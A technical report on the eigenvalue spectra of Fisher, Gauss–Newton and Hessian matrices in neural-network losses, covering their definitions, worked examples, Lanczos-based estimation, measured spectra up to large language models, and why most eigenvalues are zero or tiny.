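# The Fisher information spectrum of neural-network losses: how weak curvature directions limit identifiability and optimisation

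## Fisher, Gauss–Newton and Hessian matrices of a network's loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that maps an input such as an image to an output such as a list of class probabilities. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels of the training examples. Near the trained weights, the loss typically rises steeply along a few combinations of weights and barely rises along most others. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix and the Fisher information matrix quantify these differences.

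A flat direction in the loss may mean that the data cannot determine the weights along it, that training is slow along it, or that it does not matter. People often conflate these conclusions, but which of them follows depends partly on whether the small eigenvalue belongs to the Fisher, Gauss–Newton or Hessian matrix. These matrices are equal only under conditions that real networks often do not meet.

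### The loss near one setting of the weights

Write θ for the list of all the weights and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The Hessian H is the square table of second derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. For a small change d of the weights,

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

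The term ∇Lᵀd is the sum of each slope times the corresponding change. At a minimum the slopes are zero, so only the last term is left. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this form to relate the Hessian to the sharpness of a minimum. The approximation holds for small d, except at some special points where it describes the loss poorly however small d is.

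An eigenvector of H is a direction u that H only scales, so that Hu = λu, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has as many mutually perpendicular eigenvectors as the network has weights. At a minimum of the loss, a step of length t along one of them changes the loss by ½λt², and the changes from steps along several of them add. A strong direction is an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, and a weak direction is one with a small eigenvalue. The spectrum is the set of all eigenvalues. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest positive one, and it is a crude measure of how much the curvature differs between directions.

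Two weights are enough to see all of this. Take the model

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + noise,

with noise of mean zero and variance 1, and with independent inputs of mean zero whose mean squares are 100 for x1 and 0.01 for x2. Let the loss be half the squared prediction error, averaged over inputs and noise. If the weights are off from their true values by d1 and d2, the loss exceeds its minimum by

½(100·d1² + 0.01·d2²).

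The Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, so its condition number is 10,000. An error of 0.1 in w1 raises the loss by 0.5, the same increase as an error of 10 in w2. The loss grows with the square of the error, so a condition number of 10,000 corresponds to a hundredfold difference in distance.

### The Fisher matrix measures movement of the output distribution

Unlike the Hessian, which depends on the training labels through the loss, the Fisher matrix can be defined without them by treating the network as a statistical model. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) explains this interpretation. For each input x, the network defines a probability distribution p(y|x,θ) over possible labels y. With squared error, this is a bell curve of fixed variance centred on the network's output. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification,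 it is the set of class probabilities that the softmax function computes from the raw outputs. The loss is then the average of −log p(y|x,θ) over the training examples, up to a constant.

Let g be the gradient of log p(y|x,θ) with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix is

F(θ) = the average of ggᵀ over inputs x, and over labels y drawn from p(y|x,θ).

The labels here come from the model itself. Nobody has to observe anything except the inputs.

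What F measures is how far the output distribution moves when the weights do. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: for two distributions p and q, the average of log p − log q when the outcomes come from p. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a small change of weights,

KL(p at θ, p at θ + d) ≈ ½ dᵀFd.

For the derivation, we expand log p(y|x,θ + d) to second order in d and average over labels drawn from the model at θ. The first-order term contains the average of g = ∇p/p. This average is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. The second-order term contains the Hessian of log p, which equals ∇²p/p − ggᵀ. The average of ∇²p/p is zero for the same reason, and the average of −ggᵀ is −F. Since log p(y|x,θ + d) has a minus sign in the divergence, the divergence is ½ dᵀFd to second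 order.

The derivation also shows that F equals the average of the negative Hessian of log p. Unlike the first form, this one requires second derivatives. Soen and Sun, in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, therefore exclude from it networks that use the ReLU activation function, max(z, 0), which has a kink at zero.

One can check the result directly in the two-weight example. Two bell curves of variance 1 whose centres lie δ apart have a divergence of δ²/2. Changing the weights by d1 and d2 shifts the centre by d1·x1 + d2·x2. Averaging half the square of this shift over the inputs gives ½(100·d1² + 0.01·d2²), which is exact here, so F also has the eigenvalues 100 and 0.01. In a weak direction the output distribution hardly moves, and in a direction with eigenvalue zero it does not move at all to this order. Soen and Sun note that an observation contains no information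 about a change in the parameters that leaves the model unchanged.

### Where the Hessian and the Fisher matrix part ways

That both matrices came out the same in the example is a consequence of its being linear. For a network in general, let z be its outputs for one input, J the table of first derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, and ℓ the loss on one example. The chain rule splits the Hessian in two:

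H = average of JᵀAJ + average of Σₖ rₖ∇²zₖ.

Here A is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs, and rₖ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to output k. For half the squared error, A is the identity matrix and rₖ is the residual, prediction minus label. For softmax with cross-entropy, rₖ is again a kind of residual, the predicted probability of class k minus a label that is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise.

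The first average is the Gauss–Newton matrix G. It is the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation at θ and the loss function is left unchanged. When ℓ is convex in the outputs, as both of these losses are, G has no negative eigenvalues. The second average contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, ∇²zₖ, weighted by the residuals. In the two-weight regression the output is linear in the weights, so every ∇²zₖ is zero and the second average is zero for any labels.

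The Fisher matrix F has the same form as G, with a matrix B in place of A. By the chain rule, g = Jᵀ∇_z log p, so F is the average of JᵀBJ, where B is the Fisher matrix of the label distribution with respect to the outputs z. Hence F = G whenever B = A. This condition holds for squared error and for softmax with cross-entropy because A does not depend on the label, so averaging over labels drawn from the model leaves it unchanged. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that the condition holds for all exponential families, provided the network outputs their natural parameters.

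The proviso matters for a network that Martens considers, which outputs the mean and log-variance of a Gaussian distribution. These are not the distribution's natural parameters. With mean 0, log-variance 0 and an observed value of 2, the matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2) and one negative eigenvalue. The loss is therefore not convex in the outputs, and the usual Gauss–Newton matrix is undefined, while the Fisher matrix is still defined and positive semidefinite.

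For the two common losses, then, F = G, so the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian when the residual term is zero. This happens, for example, when the network fits the data perfectly, because every residual is then zero. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between the two matrices in terms of the total size of the residuals and the smoothness of the network's outputs. For cross-entropy, however, a near-perfect fit does not by itself make the residual term small compared with G. Take two classes and let p be the probability that the network gives the correct one. The residual has size 1 − p and the curvature A is p(1 − p), so both shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1. The gap between H and G closes, but G also goes to zero.

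The Hessian also coincides with the Fisher matrix when the model is correctly specified and its parameters are the true ones, a condition given by Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*. The residuals are not zero, because the labels are noisy, but they cancel because they average to zero at each input. With a finite number of noisy examples, the cancellation is only approximate. The same cancellation explains why the Fisher matrix never contains a residual term. Its labels are drawn from the model, so the current weights are, by construction, the true ones for those labels.

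Outside these two cases, the matrices can differ greatly. One example is the network z = b·max(a·x, 0), which has two weights in successive layers, with half the squared error as the loss and a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1. When a and b are positive, the output is a·b, so the fit is perfect wherever a·b = 1.

At a = b = ½ the output is ¼ and the residual is −¾. The Gauss–Newton matrix G has eigenvalue ½ along the direction in which a and b rise together and eigenvalue 0 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The Hessian has the same eigenvectors, but its eigenvalues are −¼ and ¾ respectively, so the loss curves downwards along the first direction and has its sharpest curvature along the second, where G has none. At a = b = 1, where the example is fitted exactly, both matrices have eigenvalues 2 and 0.

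These negative eigenvalues can only come from the residual term, since G has none. A point where they occur is not a minimum, and they cannot be detected from any Fisher matrix.

In the small example network, the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix differ even though the activations are piecewise linear. ReLU is linear away from its kink, but the network's output depends on products of weights from different layers, so it is not linear in the weights. This contradicts Martens's statement that the two matrices coincide wherever the Hessian exists for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) make the more limited claim that only the diagonal of the residual term is zero for ReLU, which I think is right.

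Dauphin and colleagues also give evidence that the residual term matters in practice, not only in toy networks. They trained image classifiers with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the loss proportional to the length of the gradient, which makes each update depend on the Hessian. Without the penalty, ImageNet classifiers with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, reached the same test accuracy of 76.8%. Increasing the penalty raised accuracy for GELU up to a certain strength and lowered it for ReLU. They then gave ReLU an artificial second derivative and removed GELU's, and found that these changes controlled how well the penalty worked. Second derivatives of the activation enter the Hessian only through the residual term, so this is fairly direct evidence that dropping the term leaves out curvature information that matters during training.

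### The empirical Fisher is a different matrix

A fourth matrix, the empirical Fisher, is so similar to the Fisher matrix that the two often share a name. It is the average of ggᵀ over the training examples with their observed labels, whereas the Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model's distribution p(y|x,θ). The empirical Fisher is therefore not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix, as Kunstner and colleagues stress. Replacing each observed label with a single draw from p(y|x,θ) gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix.

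For squared error with one output, the empirical Fisher is the average of r²JᵀJ, which is the Gauss–Newton matrix with each example weighted by its squared residual. It is therefore zero at a perfect fit, while the Fisher matrix and the Hessian generally are not. In the two-layer network above, the empirical Fisher has no strong direction at a = b = 1.

Far from a good fit, the empirical Fisher instead overestimates the Fisher. In the two-weight regression with Gaussian inputs and w1 off by 1, the Fisher eigenvalues are still 100 and 0.01, but those of the empirical Fisher, with unlimited data, are 30,100 and 1.01. The two matrices agree at the true weights, where the squared residual averages 1 regardless of the input. Kunstner and colleagues state the general conditions for this agreement: the model must be able to represent the true distribution of labels, and there must be enough data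 relative to the model's capacity. They consider both unlikely to hold in practice, especially for large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. The empirical Fisher measures the size and spread of the gradients of individual examples, and using it as a substitute for curvature can badly distort an optimiser's steps.

Karakida and colleagues use the term "empirical" Fisher information matrix for the Fisher matrix averaged over the training inputs instead of the full input distribution. This usage is common among statisticians but can mislead, because the matrix does not use the observed labels. Karakida and colleagues' results therefore concern the Fisher matrix as defined above. They also write the KL divergence as dᵀFd, without the factor ½.

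In this report, "Fisher matrix" means the Fisher matrix with respect to the network's weights. Fisher matrices can also be defined with respect to the network's outputs, as with the matrix B above, or with respect to its inputs or internal activations. In the two-weight regression, the Fisher information about the output is 1 for every input, and the Fisher matrix with respect to the inputs has entries made of products of w1 and w2. Neither has the eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 of the Fisher matrix with respect to the weights.

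### Eigenvalues depend on the units of the weights

Even then, the eigenvalues depend on how the parameters are scaled, as well as on the model and the data. If we measure w2 in units 100 times larger, so that w2 = 100·v2, a change of 1 in v2 is a change of 100 in w2, and the curvature along v2 is 0.01 × 100² = 100. Both eigenvalues are now 100, and the condition number has fallen from 10,000 to 1. The rescaling doesn't change the model's predictions or the KL divergence between any two settings of the model.

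A smooth, invertible change of coordinates with derivative matrix K turns F into K⁻ᵀFK⁻¹, as Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) work through in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. The Hessian follows the same rule at a minimum. Such a change can stretch the nonzero eigenvalues by any amount, but it preserves the rank, meaning the number of eigenvalues that are not zero. Whether a matrix has zero eigenvalues therefore depends on the model and the inputs, while the size of a nonzero eigenvalue also depends on the units of the parameters.

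The eigenvalues can also change while the coordinates stay fixed. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues used this to turn a minimum into an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In the two-layer network, going from a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1 raises the largest eigenvalue from 2 to 100.01, while the other stays at zero.

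Kristiadi and colleagues trace the problem to an unstated choice of metric. An eigenvalue compares curvature with length in weight space, and people normally use Euclidean length in whatever coordinates the weights happen to have. If we write this choice as a matrix M and transform it along with everything else, the eigenvalues of M⁻¹H stay the same when the coordinates change. In the example, a unit of v2 then has length 100, and the eigenvalues return to 100 and 0.01. This makes the eigenvalues consistent but does not show that the original metric was the right one. The Fisher matrix could replace it, but would need modification in networks with more weights than the data can constrain, because there it has zero eigenvalues.

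A simpler source of disagreement is the scaling of the loss. Dangel and colleagues warn that software does not separate the loss on one example from the factor used to combine examples. PyTorch's default squared-error loss, for instance, leaves out the ½ and averages over output coordinates as well as examples, so in the two-weight regression it would give Hessian eigenvalues of 200 and 0.02. Summing over examples instead of averaging multiplies every eigenvalue by the number of examples. A common factor does not change the condition number, but one has to check the scaling convention before comparing raw eigenvalues from two papers.

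## Measured eigenvalue spectra, from small classifiers to language models

The Hessian of ResNet20, a small image classifier with about 270,000 weights, has 73 billion entries, which take up roughly 290 gigabytes at four bytes each. The Hessian of a language model with 120 billion weights has more than 10²² entries, which no computer can hold. Published spectra of large networks are therefore estimates, and they are much more reliable for the large eigenvalues than for the small ones.

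### Estimating a spectrum from matrix-vector products

One can multiply a Hessian by a vector without ever writing the Hessian down. For a fixed vector v, the product ∇Lᵀv is a single number that depends on the weights, and its gradient with respect to the weights is Hv. Software that differentiates automatically can thus compute Hv by differentiating twice. A cruder route compares the gradients at two nearby points:

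Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) uses the cruder method because it needs only ordinary gradients, which existing training software already computes across many processors. Each matrix-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients.

The Lanczos algorithm turns a chain of such products into estimates of eigenvalues. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) uses this version:

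1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁.
2. Multiply it by H to get z, and record α₁ = q₁ᵀz.
3. Subtract from z its component along q₁ and, in later rounds, along every earlier q as well. Record the length of the remainder as β₁, and divide the remainder by β₁ to get q₂.
4. Repeat with q₂, q₃ and so on, for m rounds.
5. Build an m × m matrix T with the α's on its diagonal and the β's just above and below it. Its eigenvalues are the Ritz values. Give each one a weight equal to the squared first entry of its eigenvector.

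In the two-weight regression, where H has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, suppose q₁ points equally along both weights. The first round gives α₁ = 50.005, the mean of the two eigenvalues, and β₁ = 49.995. The second gives α₂ = 50.005, so T has rows (50.005, 49.995) and (49.995, 50.005). Its eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, each with weight ½. Two rounds recover the whole spectrum because H has only two eigenvalues, whereas for a model with billions of weights, ten rounds give a ten-point summary of the spectrum.

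That summary preserves the moments of the spectrum, meaning the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on. For every power k up to 2m − 1, the weighted sum of the Ritz values raised to the power k equals q₁ᵀHᵏq₁. If uᵢ are the eigenvectors of H, this is also the sum of (uᵢᵀq₁)²λᵢᵏ. For a random q₁ in a network with p weights, (uᵢᵀq₁)² is 1/p on average, so the sum is on average the mean of λᵏ over all the eigenvalues. A single random vector, or probe, gives a noisy estimate of that mean, and averaging over several probes reduces the noise. *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training language models to work with low-precision weights, averages over several probes and then replaces each Ritz value with a narrow bell curve to get a smooth density. The full procedure is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. The paper averages the loss over 200,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads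 and predicts.

Lanczos works for any symmetric matrix, including the Fisher matrix. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2026) uses random probes to estimate the Fisher matrix directly. For each input and each possible label, the method multiplies the log-likelihood by a random sign and by the square root of the label's probability, treating that square root as a constant, and sums the results. The outer product of this sum's gradient with itself equals, on average, the Fisher matrix summed over inputs, and computing the gradient takes one backward pass per batch. Each draw is good for estimating single diagonal entries or the sum of the eigenvalues, but it has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so it is not good for finding how that sum is divided among the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues.

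### Why eigenvalues near zero stay blurred

Ten Lanczos iterations determine the first 19 moments of the spectrum. High moments depend almost entirely on the largest eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is twice the size of another, it contributes about 500,000 times as much to the 19th moment. A few iterations are therefore enough to approximately locate a large, isolated eigenvalue. Eigenvalues near zero, whether 0.01 or 0.000001, contribute almost nothing to any moment, so they are hard to distinguish from one another.

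*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) shows how severe this is with a run on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open language model, using text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A random probe gives each eigenvector an average weight of one in 70 billion, so multiplying a measured weight by 70 billion gives roughly the number of eigenvalues it represents.

| Ritz value | Weight | Weight × 70 billion |
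|---|---|---|
| −82,222 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 |
| −81,375 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.8 |
| −50,411 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3 |
| −36,873 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.4 |
| −22,339 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 |
| −7,015 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14 |
| 0.0145 | 1.0000 | 70 billion |
| 4,249 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26 |
| 11,932 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 |
| 21,408 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.6 |

Nine of the ten values together account for about 50 eigenvalues, and the tenth, 0.0145, represents all the others. Those others need not all be close to 0.0145, because a thousand extra eigenvalues of size 100 would raise the average squared eigenvalue by less than 0.1% and change the higher moments by even less.

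Running more Lanczos rounds narrows the blur around zero, but slowly. When a matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the width of the blur shrinks roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of rounds. A Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so zero is at the end of the range, where Lanczos resolves best, and the width shrinks roughly as 1/m². Even at this faster rate, separating eigenvalues ten orders of magnitude below the largest takes tens of thousands of rounds.

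Memory usually runs out long before that. Step 3 needs every earlier q, and each q has one entry per network weight. For 120 billion weights, stored as four-byte numbers, each vector takes 480 gigabytes. Keeping only the last two would be enough in exact arithmetic, since z has no component along the others. But in floating-point arithmetic the q's gradually stop being perpendicular, and the algorithm produces extra copies, known as ghosts, of eigenvalues it has already found. Granziol tried both keeping all the vectors and keeping only the recent ones on a 1.5-billion-weight model, and saw several ghosts within 25 rounds when keeping only the recent ones. The paper recommends staying below 20 rounds and often uses 10 for the largest models. The two most negative values in the table differ by about 1% and could be an eigenvalue and its ghost.

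Rounding also limits how small an eigenvalue can be reliably measured. Float32, the standard four-byte format, has a relative precision of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The usual guarantee for a computed eigenvalue is an error on the order of that precision times the *largest* eigenvalue, or about 0.01 here. On a sample of news text, the same 70-billion-weight model had a central Ritz value of 0.0000011 instead of 0.0145. Granziol hesitates to treat the smaller value as zero because it is about ten times the machine precision. But the largest eigenvalue is about 70,000, so 0.0000011 is far below the expected rounding error and 0.0145 is barely above it, and neither is good evidence of curvature. Granziol seems right to conclude more broadly that these runs cannot show whether most eigenvalues are exactly zero or just very small.

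The finite-difference formula also introduces an error that depends on the step size ε. A large ε averages the curvature over a long stretch of weight space, while a small ε requires subtracting two nearly equal gradients, which magnifies rounding error. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best step size leaves a typical error of 10⁻⁵ in float32 and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a two-byte format common in training. If v is a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, Hv has length |λ|, so a single product cannot reveal eigenvalues smaller in magnitude than this error.

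### Bulk and outliers in image classifiers

The early studies avoided most of these difficulties by using small networks. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians and plotted histograms of all the eigenvalues. They trained networks on MNIST handwritten digits, random patterns and simple two-dimensional data. After training, the spectrum had a group of eigenvalues at zero and separate, larger ones that changed with the data.

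Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, extended the measurements to full spectra of deep classifiers, at different stages of training and with different sample sizes. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) also estimated spectral densities for deep networks. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) gives what was by then the standard description of the spectrum, a bulk plus C outliers, where C is the number of classes. Researchers had seen this pattern in both small and large networks.

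This description mostly covers the outliers. On a linear axis, a million eigenvalues of exactly zero look the same as a million spread between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³, because both make a spike at zero. Later work found more structure by plotting the eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale, which is needed to tell the two cases apart.

### Log-uniform spectra and power laws

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, found that the small eigenvalues of both the Hessian and the Fisher matrix spread uniformly over an exponentially large range, with about as many in each factor of ten. Physicists who study models with many parameters call such a spectrum "sloppy". The eigenvalues of the input data's correlation matrix follow the same pattern after a sharp initial drop.

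For a fully connected network with about 0.8 million weights, Yang and colleagues counted the Hessian eigenvalues with absolute value at least ε/(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples and ε is a constant. They found about 2,500, or 0.3% of the number of weights, and call this count the effective dimensionality. It marks where a steadily falling curve crosses a threshold that drops as n grows, so it is not a count of outliers. If the spectrum is log-uniform near the threshold, each doubling of n adds the same number of directions.

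Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, measured the small eigenvalues without Lanczos. They trained ResNet20 to perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and estimated the network's Fisher matrix from 1,500 images. The estimate is a sum of 15,000 outer products of gradients, one for each image and possible label. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 15,000 × 15,000 matrix of inner products between those gradients, which standard software can diagonalise completely.

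The researchers found as many strong directions as classes, consistent with the older picture, and below them a long tail in which the density of eigenvalues fell roughly as 1/λ. The tail developed during training, as the number of moderate eigenvalues fell and the number of small ones rose. A network trained on shuffled labels still learned to fit them perfectly, but its moderate and large eigenvalues became more numerous and its smallest ones less so, which shows that the architecture alone does not produce the 1/λ tail.

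A sum of 15,000 outer products has at most 15,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 255,000 of the 270,000 are zero by construction. Bauer and colleagues checked that the spectrum stabilises as the number of images increases, especially in its lower tail. This makes the shape of the tail more believable, but it does not establish how the remaining eigenvalues of the full Fisher matrix are distributed.

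"Log-uniform" and "density of 1/λ" describe the same spectrum. Put the eigenvalues in decreasing order and suppose that each is a fixed fraction of the one before, so that the k-th is

λₖ = c·e^(−αk).

The number of eigenvalues above λ is then N(λ) = ln(c/λ)/α. The density, the rate at which N grows as λ falls, is 1/(αλ). Every factor of ten in λ contains the same number of eigenvalues, 2.3/α. This density cannot hold down to λ = 0, because the total number of eigenvalues would be infinite.

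A power law in the rank gives a different density. If

λₖ = c·k^(−s),

then N(λ) = (c/λ)^(1/s), and the density is proportional to λ^(−1−1/s). For s = 1 it falls as 1/λ², and each factor of ten contains ten times as many eigenvalues as the one above it. As s grows, the exponent approaches −1, so the log-uniform spectrum is the limit of very steep power laws.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, reported a power law of this kind for the top Hessian eigenvalues of LeNet, a small convolutional network for images, with s close to 1 and a corresponding density exponent of about 2. They warned that estimates of the eigenvalues near zero are inaccurate, so the fit applies to the upper part of the spectrum.

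The two laws imply very different condition numbers if extended to all the weights. Under a power law with s = 1, the largest eigenvalue of a network with a million weights is only a million times the smallest. Under a log-uniform law, this ratio depends exponentially on the number of eigenvalues and can be far larger. But the measurements do not clearly contradict each other. Xie and colleagues fitted the top of a Hessian spectrum, whereas Bauer and colleagues found 1/λ in the tail of a Fisher spectrum, in a different network. A single spectrum could follow a power law near the top and a log-uniform law further down. The two curves are also hard to tell apart by eye over a short range of ranks, so claims based on a straight line in a plot call for caution.

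Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, reported power-law Hessian spectra in language models as well as convolutional networks. They also claim that the fitted structure predicts how well a language model generalises during training, while sharpness measures that work for convolutional networks are nearly useless for language models. In the published abstract, they write that the structure "can effectively predict" generalisation, but in a version on the website of ByteDance's research group, they write that it can often do so "in some occasions". The weaker wording is probably safer to rely on, because they do not claim there that the relation holds for every model or every stage of training. Granziol and Juarev note that this evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion weights.

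### Language models up to 120 billion weights

Much of the work on larger models uses Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so researchers can measure the Hessian on the same kind of data the model was trained on. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) argue for why larger models are easier to compress, and their argument requires the Hessian's eigenvalues to decay fast and none to be negative. They found the fast decay, but some spectra had negative eigenvalues.

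Some of these negative values may come from using too little text. A Hessian computed from a small sample is the full Hessian plus noise, which pushes both ends of the spectrum outwards. For Pythia-12B on the Pile, Granziol found that negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample. On Wikipedia they became smaller, but large ones remained. Granziol attributes this to the model not having trained on that text, which is doubtful because the Pile includes English Wikipedia. A simpler possible explanation is that training minimised the average loss over the whole mixture, which need not minimise the loss on any one kind of text.

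Granziol and Juarev tested their method more carefully on Pythia-160M, using 1,000 examples from the Pile, sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, and the full subtraction in step 3 at every round. Storing the Lanczos vectors in bfloat16 instead of float32 halved the memory they take and made little difference, as long as the inner products and the matrix T stayed in float32. Increasing the amount of text thirtyfold did not noticeably change the spectrum either.

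The step size ε mattered much more. Clear outliers appeared only for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. They vanished at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², where the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a bad choice of ε can hide the structure that Lanczos is good at finding. The working range is also lower than the 10⁻³ to 10⁻² that the paper's rule of thumb gives for float32, which suggests that one has to find ε by trial for each model. The spectrum for Pythia-1.4B was fairly consistent across the working range. The paper presents this as a sign that curvature becomes more stable as models grow, but two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

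Comparing models of different sizes is also difficult because eigenvalues depend on the units of the weights. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* builds layer-by-layer scaling factors into the Hessian so that each layer's contribution to the spectrum stays stable as the model grows. It computes spectra for this Hessian and for a preconditioned version, in which another matrix rescales the directions.

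The largest model in this group is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev measured its Hessian on WikiText with sequences of only 64 tokens, a step of ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10 Lanczos iterations. The model was too big for them to store all the Lanczos vectors, so they did not fully reorthogonalise them. The resulting density has extremely large negative eigenvalues, as does that of the 70-billion-weight model, so the Hessian cannot be used in place of the Fisher matrix for either model.

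Granziol and Juarev interpret the negative values as directions of steep descent, which would mean that the model has not memorised the text, and they suggest a link to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. The first interpretation is reasonable, although a negative eigenvalue measures downward curvature, not slope. The link to hallucination is a guess, because the experiment did not measure false statements. They call the plot only indicative, because OpenAI has not published the training data and they lacked the resources to repeat the run with different amounts of text. The negative values may simply reflect that OpenAI did not train the model to minimise its loss on 64-token pieces of Wikipedia, so there is no particular reason for the weights to be at a minimum of that loss.

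Large negative eigenvalues do not mean that the loss can be reduced much. For the eigenvalue of −82,222 from the 70-billion-weight model, the quadratic approximation gives a loss reduction of at least 41,111t² for a step of length t along the eigenvector, in whichever direction the slope is not uphill. Cross-entropy cannot go below zero, so if the loss starts at 3, the approximation must break down before t reaches 0.009, a tiny distance for a vector of 70 billion weights.

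Ten rounds leave most questions about these models' spectra unanswered. They produce at most ten distinct values, too few to count the outliers when a language model's "classes" are the tens of thousands of tokens it can output. They cannot give a condition number, because that requires the smallest positive eigenvalue. They also cannot show whether the bulk follows a power law, a 1/λ density or neither, because nearly all of its weight falls on a single Ritz value.

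## Why most eigenvalues are zero or nearly zero

Measurements of large networks rarely distinguish an eigenvalue of exactly zero from a very small one, though algebra can distinguish them for at least some networks. Exact zeros arise when there are too few examples for the number of weights, and when some changes to the weights do not change the function the network computes. Small positive eigenvalues have other causes, and the explanations for them partly conflict.

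### Too few examples

The Fisher matrix is an average of JᵀBJ over examples, where J holds the derivatives of the C outputs with respect to the weights. For softmax,

B = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where p is the list of class probabilities and diag(p) has them on its diagonal. Every row of B sums to zero, because adding the same number to all the raw outputs does not change the probabilities. So B has rank at most C − 1, and JᵀBJ cannot have a higher rank than B. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so for n examples

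rank F ≤ n(C − 1).

For a classifier with 11 million weights and a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes, the rank of the Fisher matrix is at most 50,000 × 9 = 450,000. At least 10.55 million eigenvalues, about 96% of the total, are therefore exactly zero. With squared error, B is the identity matrix, so the bound on the rank rises to nC, or 500,000.

The only properties of the network that the argument takes into account are its numbers of outputs and weights, which limits what it can explain. ResNet20 has only 270,000 weights, so with all 50,000 training images the bound doesn't force any eigenvalues to be zero, yet Bauer and colleagues found a long tail of small eigenvalues in that network. The bound also depends on averaging over a finite set of examples. A Fisher matrix averaged over every possible image can have full rank.

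For language models, the bound n(C − 1) stops limiting the rank after relatively few tokens. Each predicted token counts as an example, and the classes are the whole vocabulary. With 12 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound exceeds the number of weights after about 240,000 tokens. A tighter bound applies to the weights below the output layer, because their gradients all pass through the last hidden layer. If this layer has 5,000 units, each token can add at most 5,000 to the rank from those weights, so the bound exceeds their number after about 2.4 million tokens. A model trained on more tokens than it has weights has seen far more than either number of tokens.

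Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, raises the same objection for small networks. Their large group of near-zero eigenvalues persists when the samples far outnumber the weights, and even for the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. It must therefore have some cause other than a shortage of examples.

### Changes that leave the function as it was

Suppose the weights can move along a smooth path θ(s) without changing the network's outputs for any input, and let v be the path's initial direction. By the chain rule, Jv = 0 for every input, so Fv, the average of JᵀBJv, is also zero. This holds for any weights, trained or not, and any amount of data.

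In a ReLU network, the rescaling of successive layers also works on one hidden unit at a time. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. Each hidden unit therefore has a null direction, which increases the incoming weights and bias in proportion to their size and decreases the outgoing weights in proportion to theirs. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) proves a matching bound for networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the data. If the inputs span r dimensions and there are K outputs, each unit that is active on some input has r + K weights but adds at most r + K − 1 to the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix.

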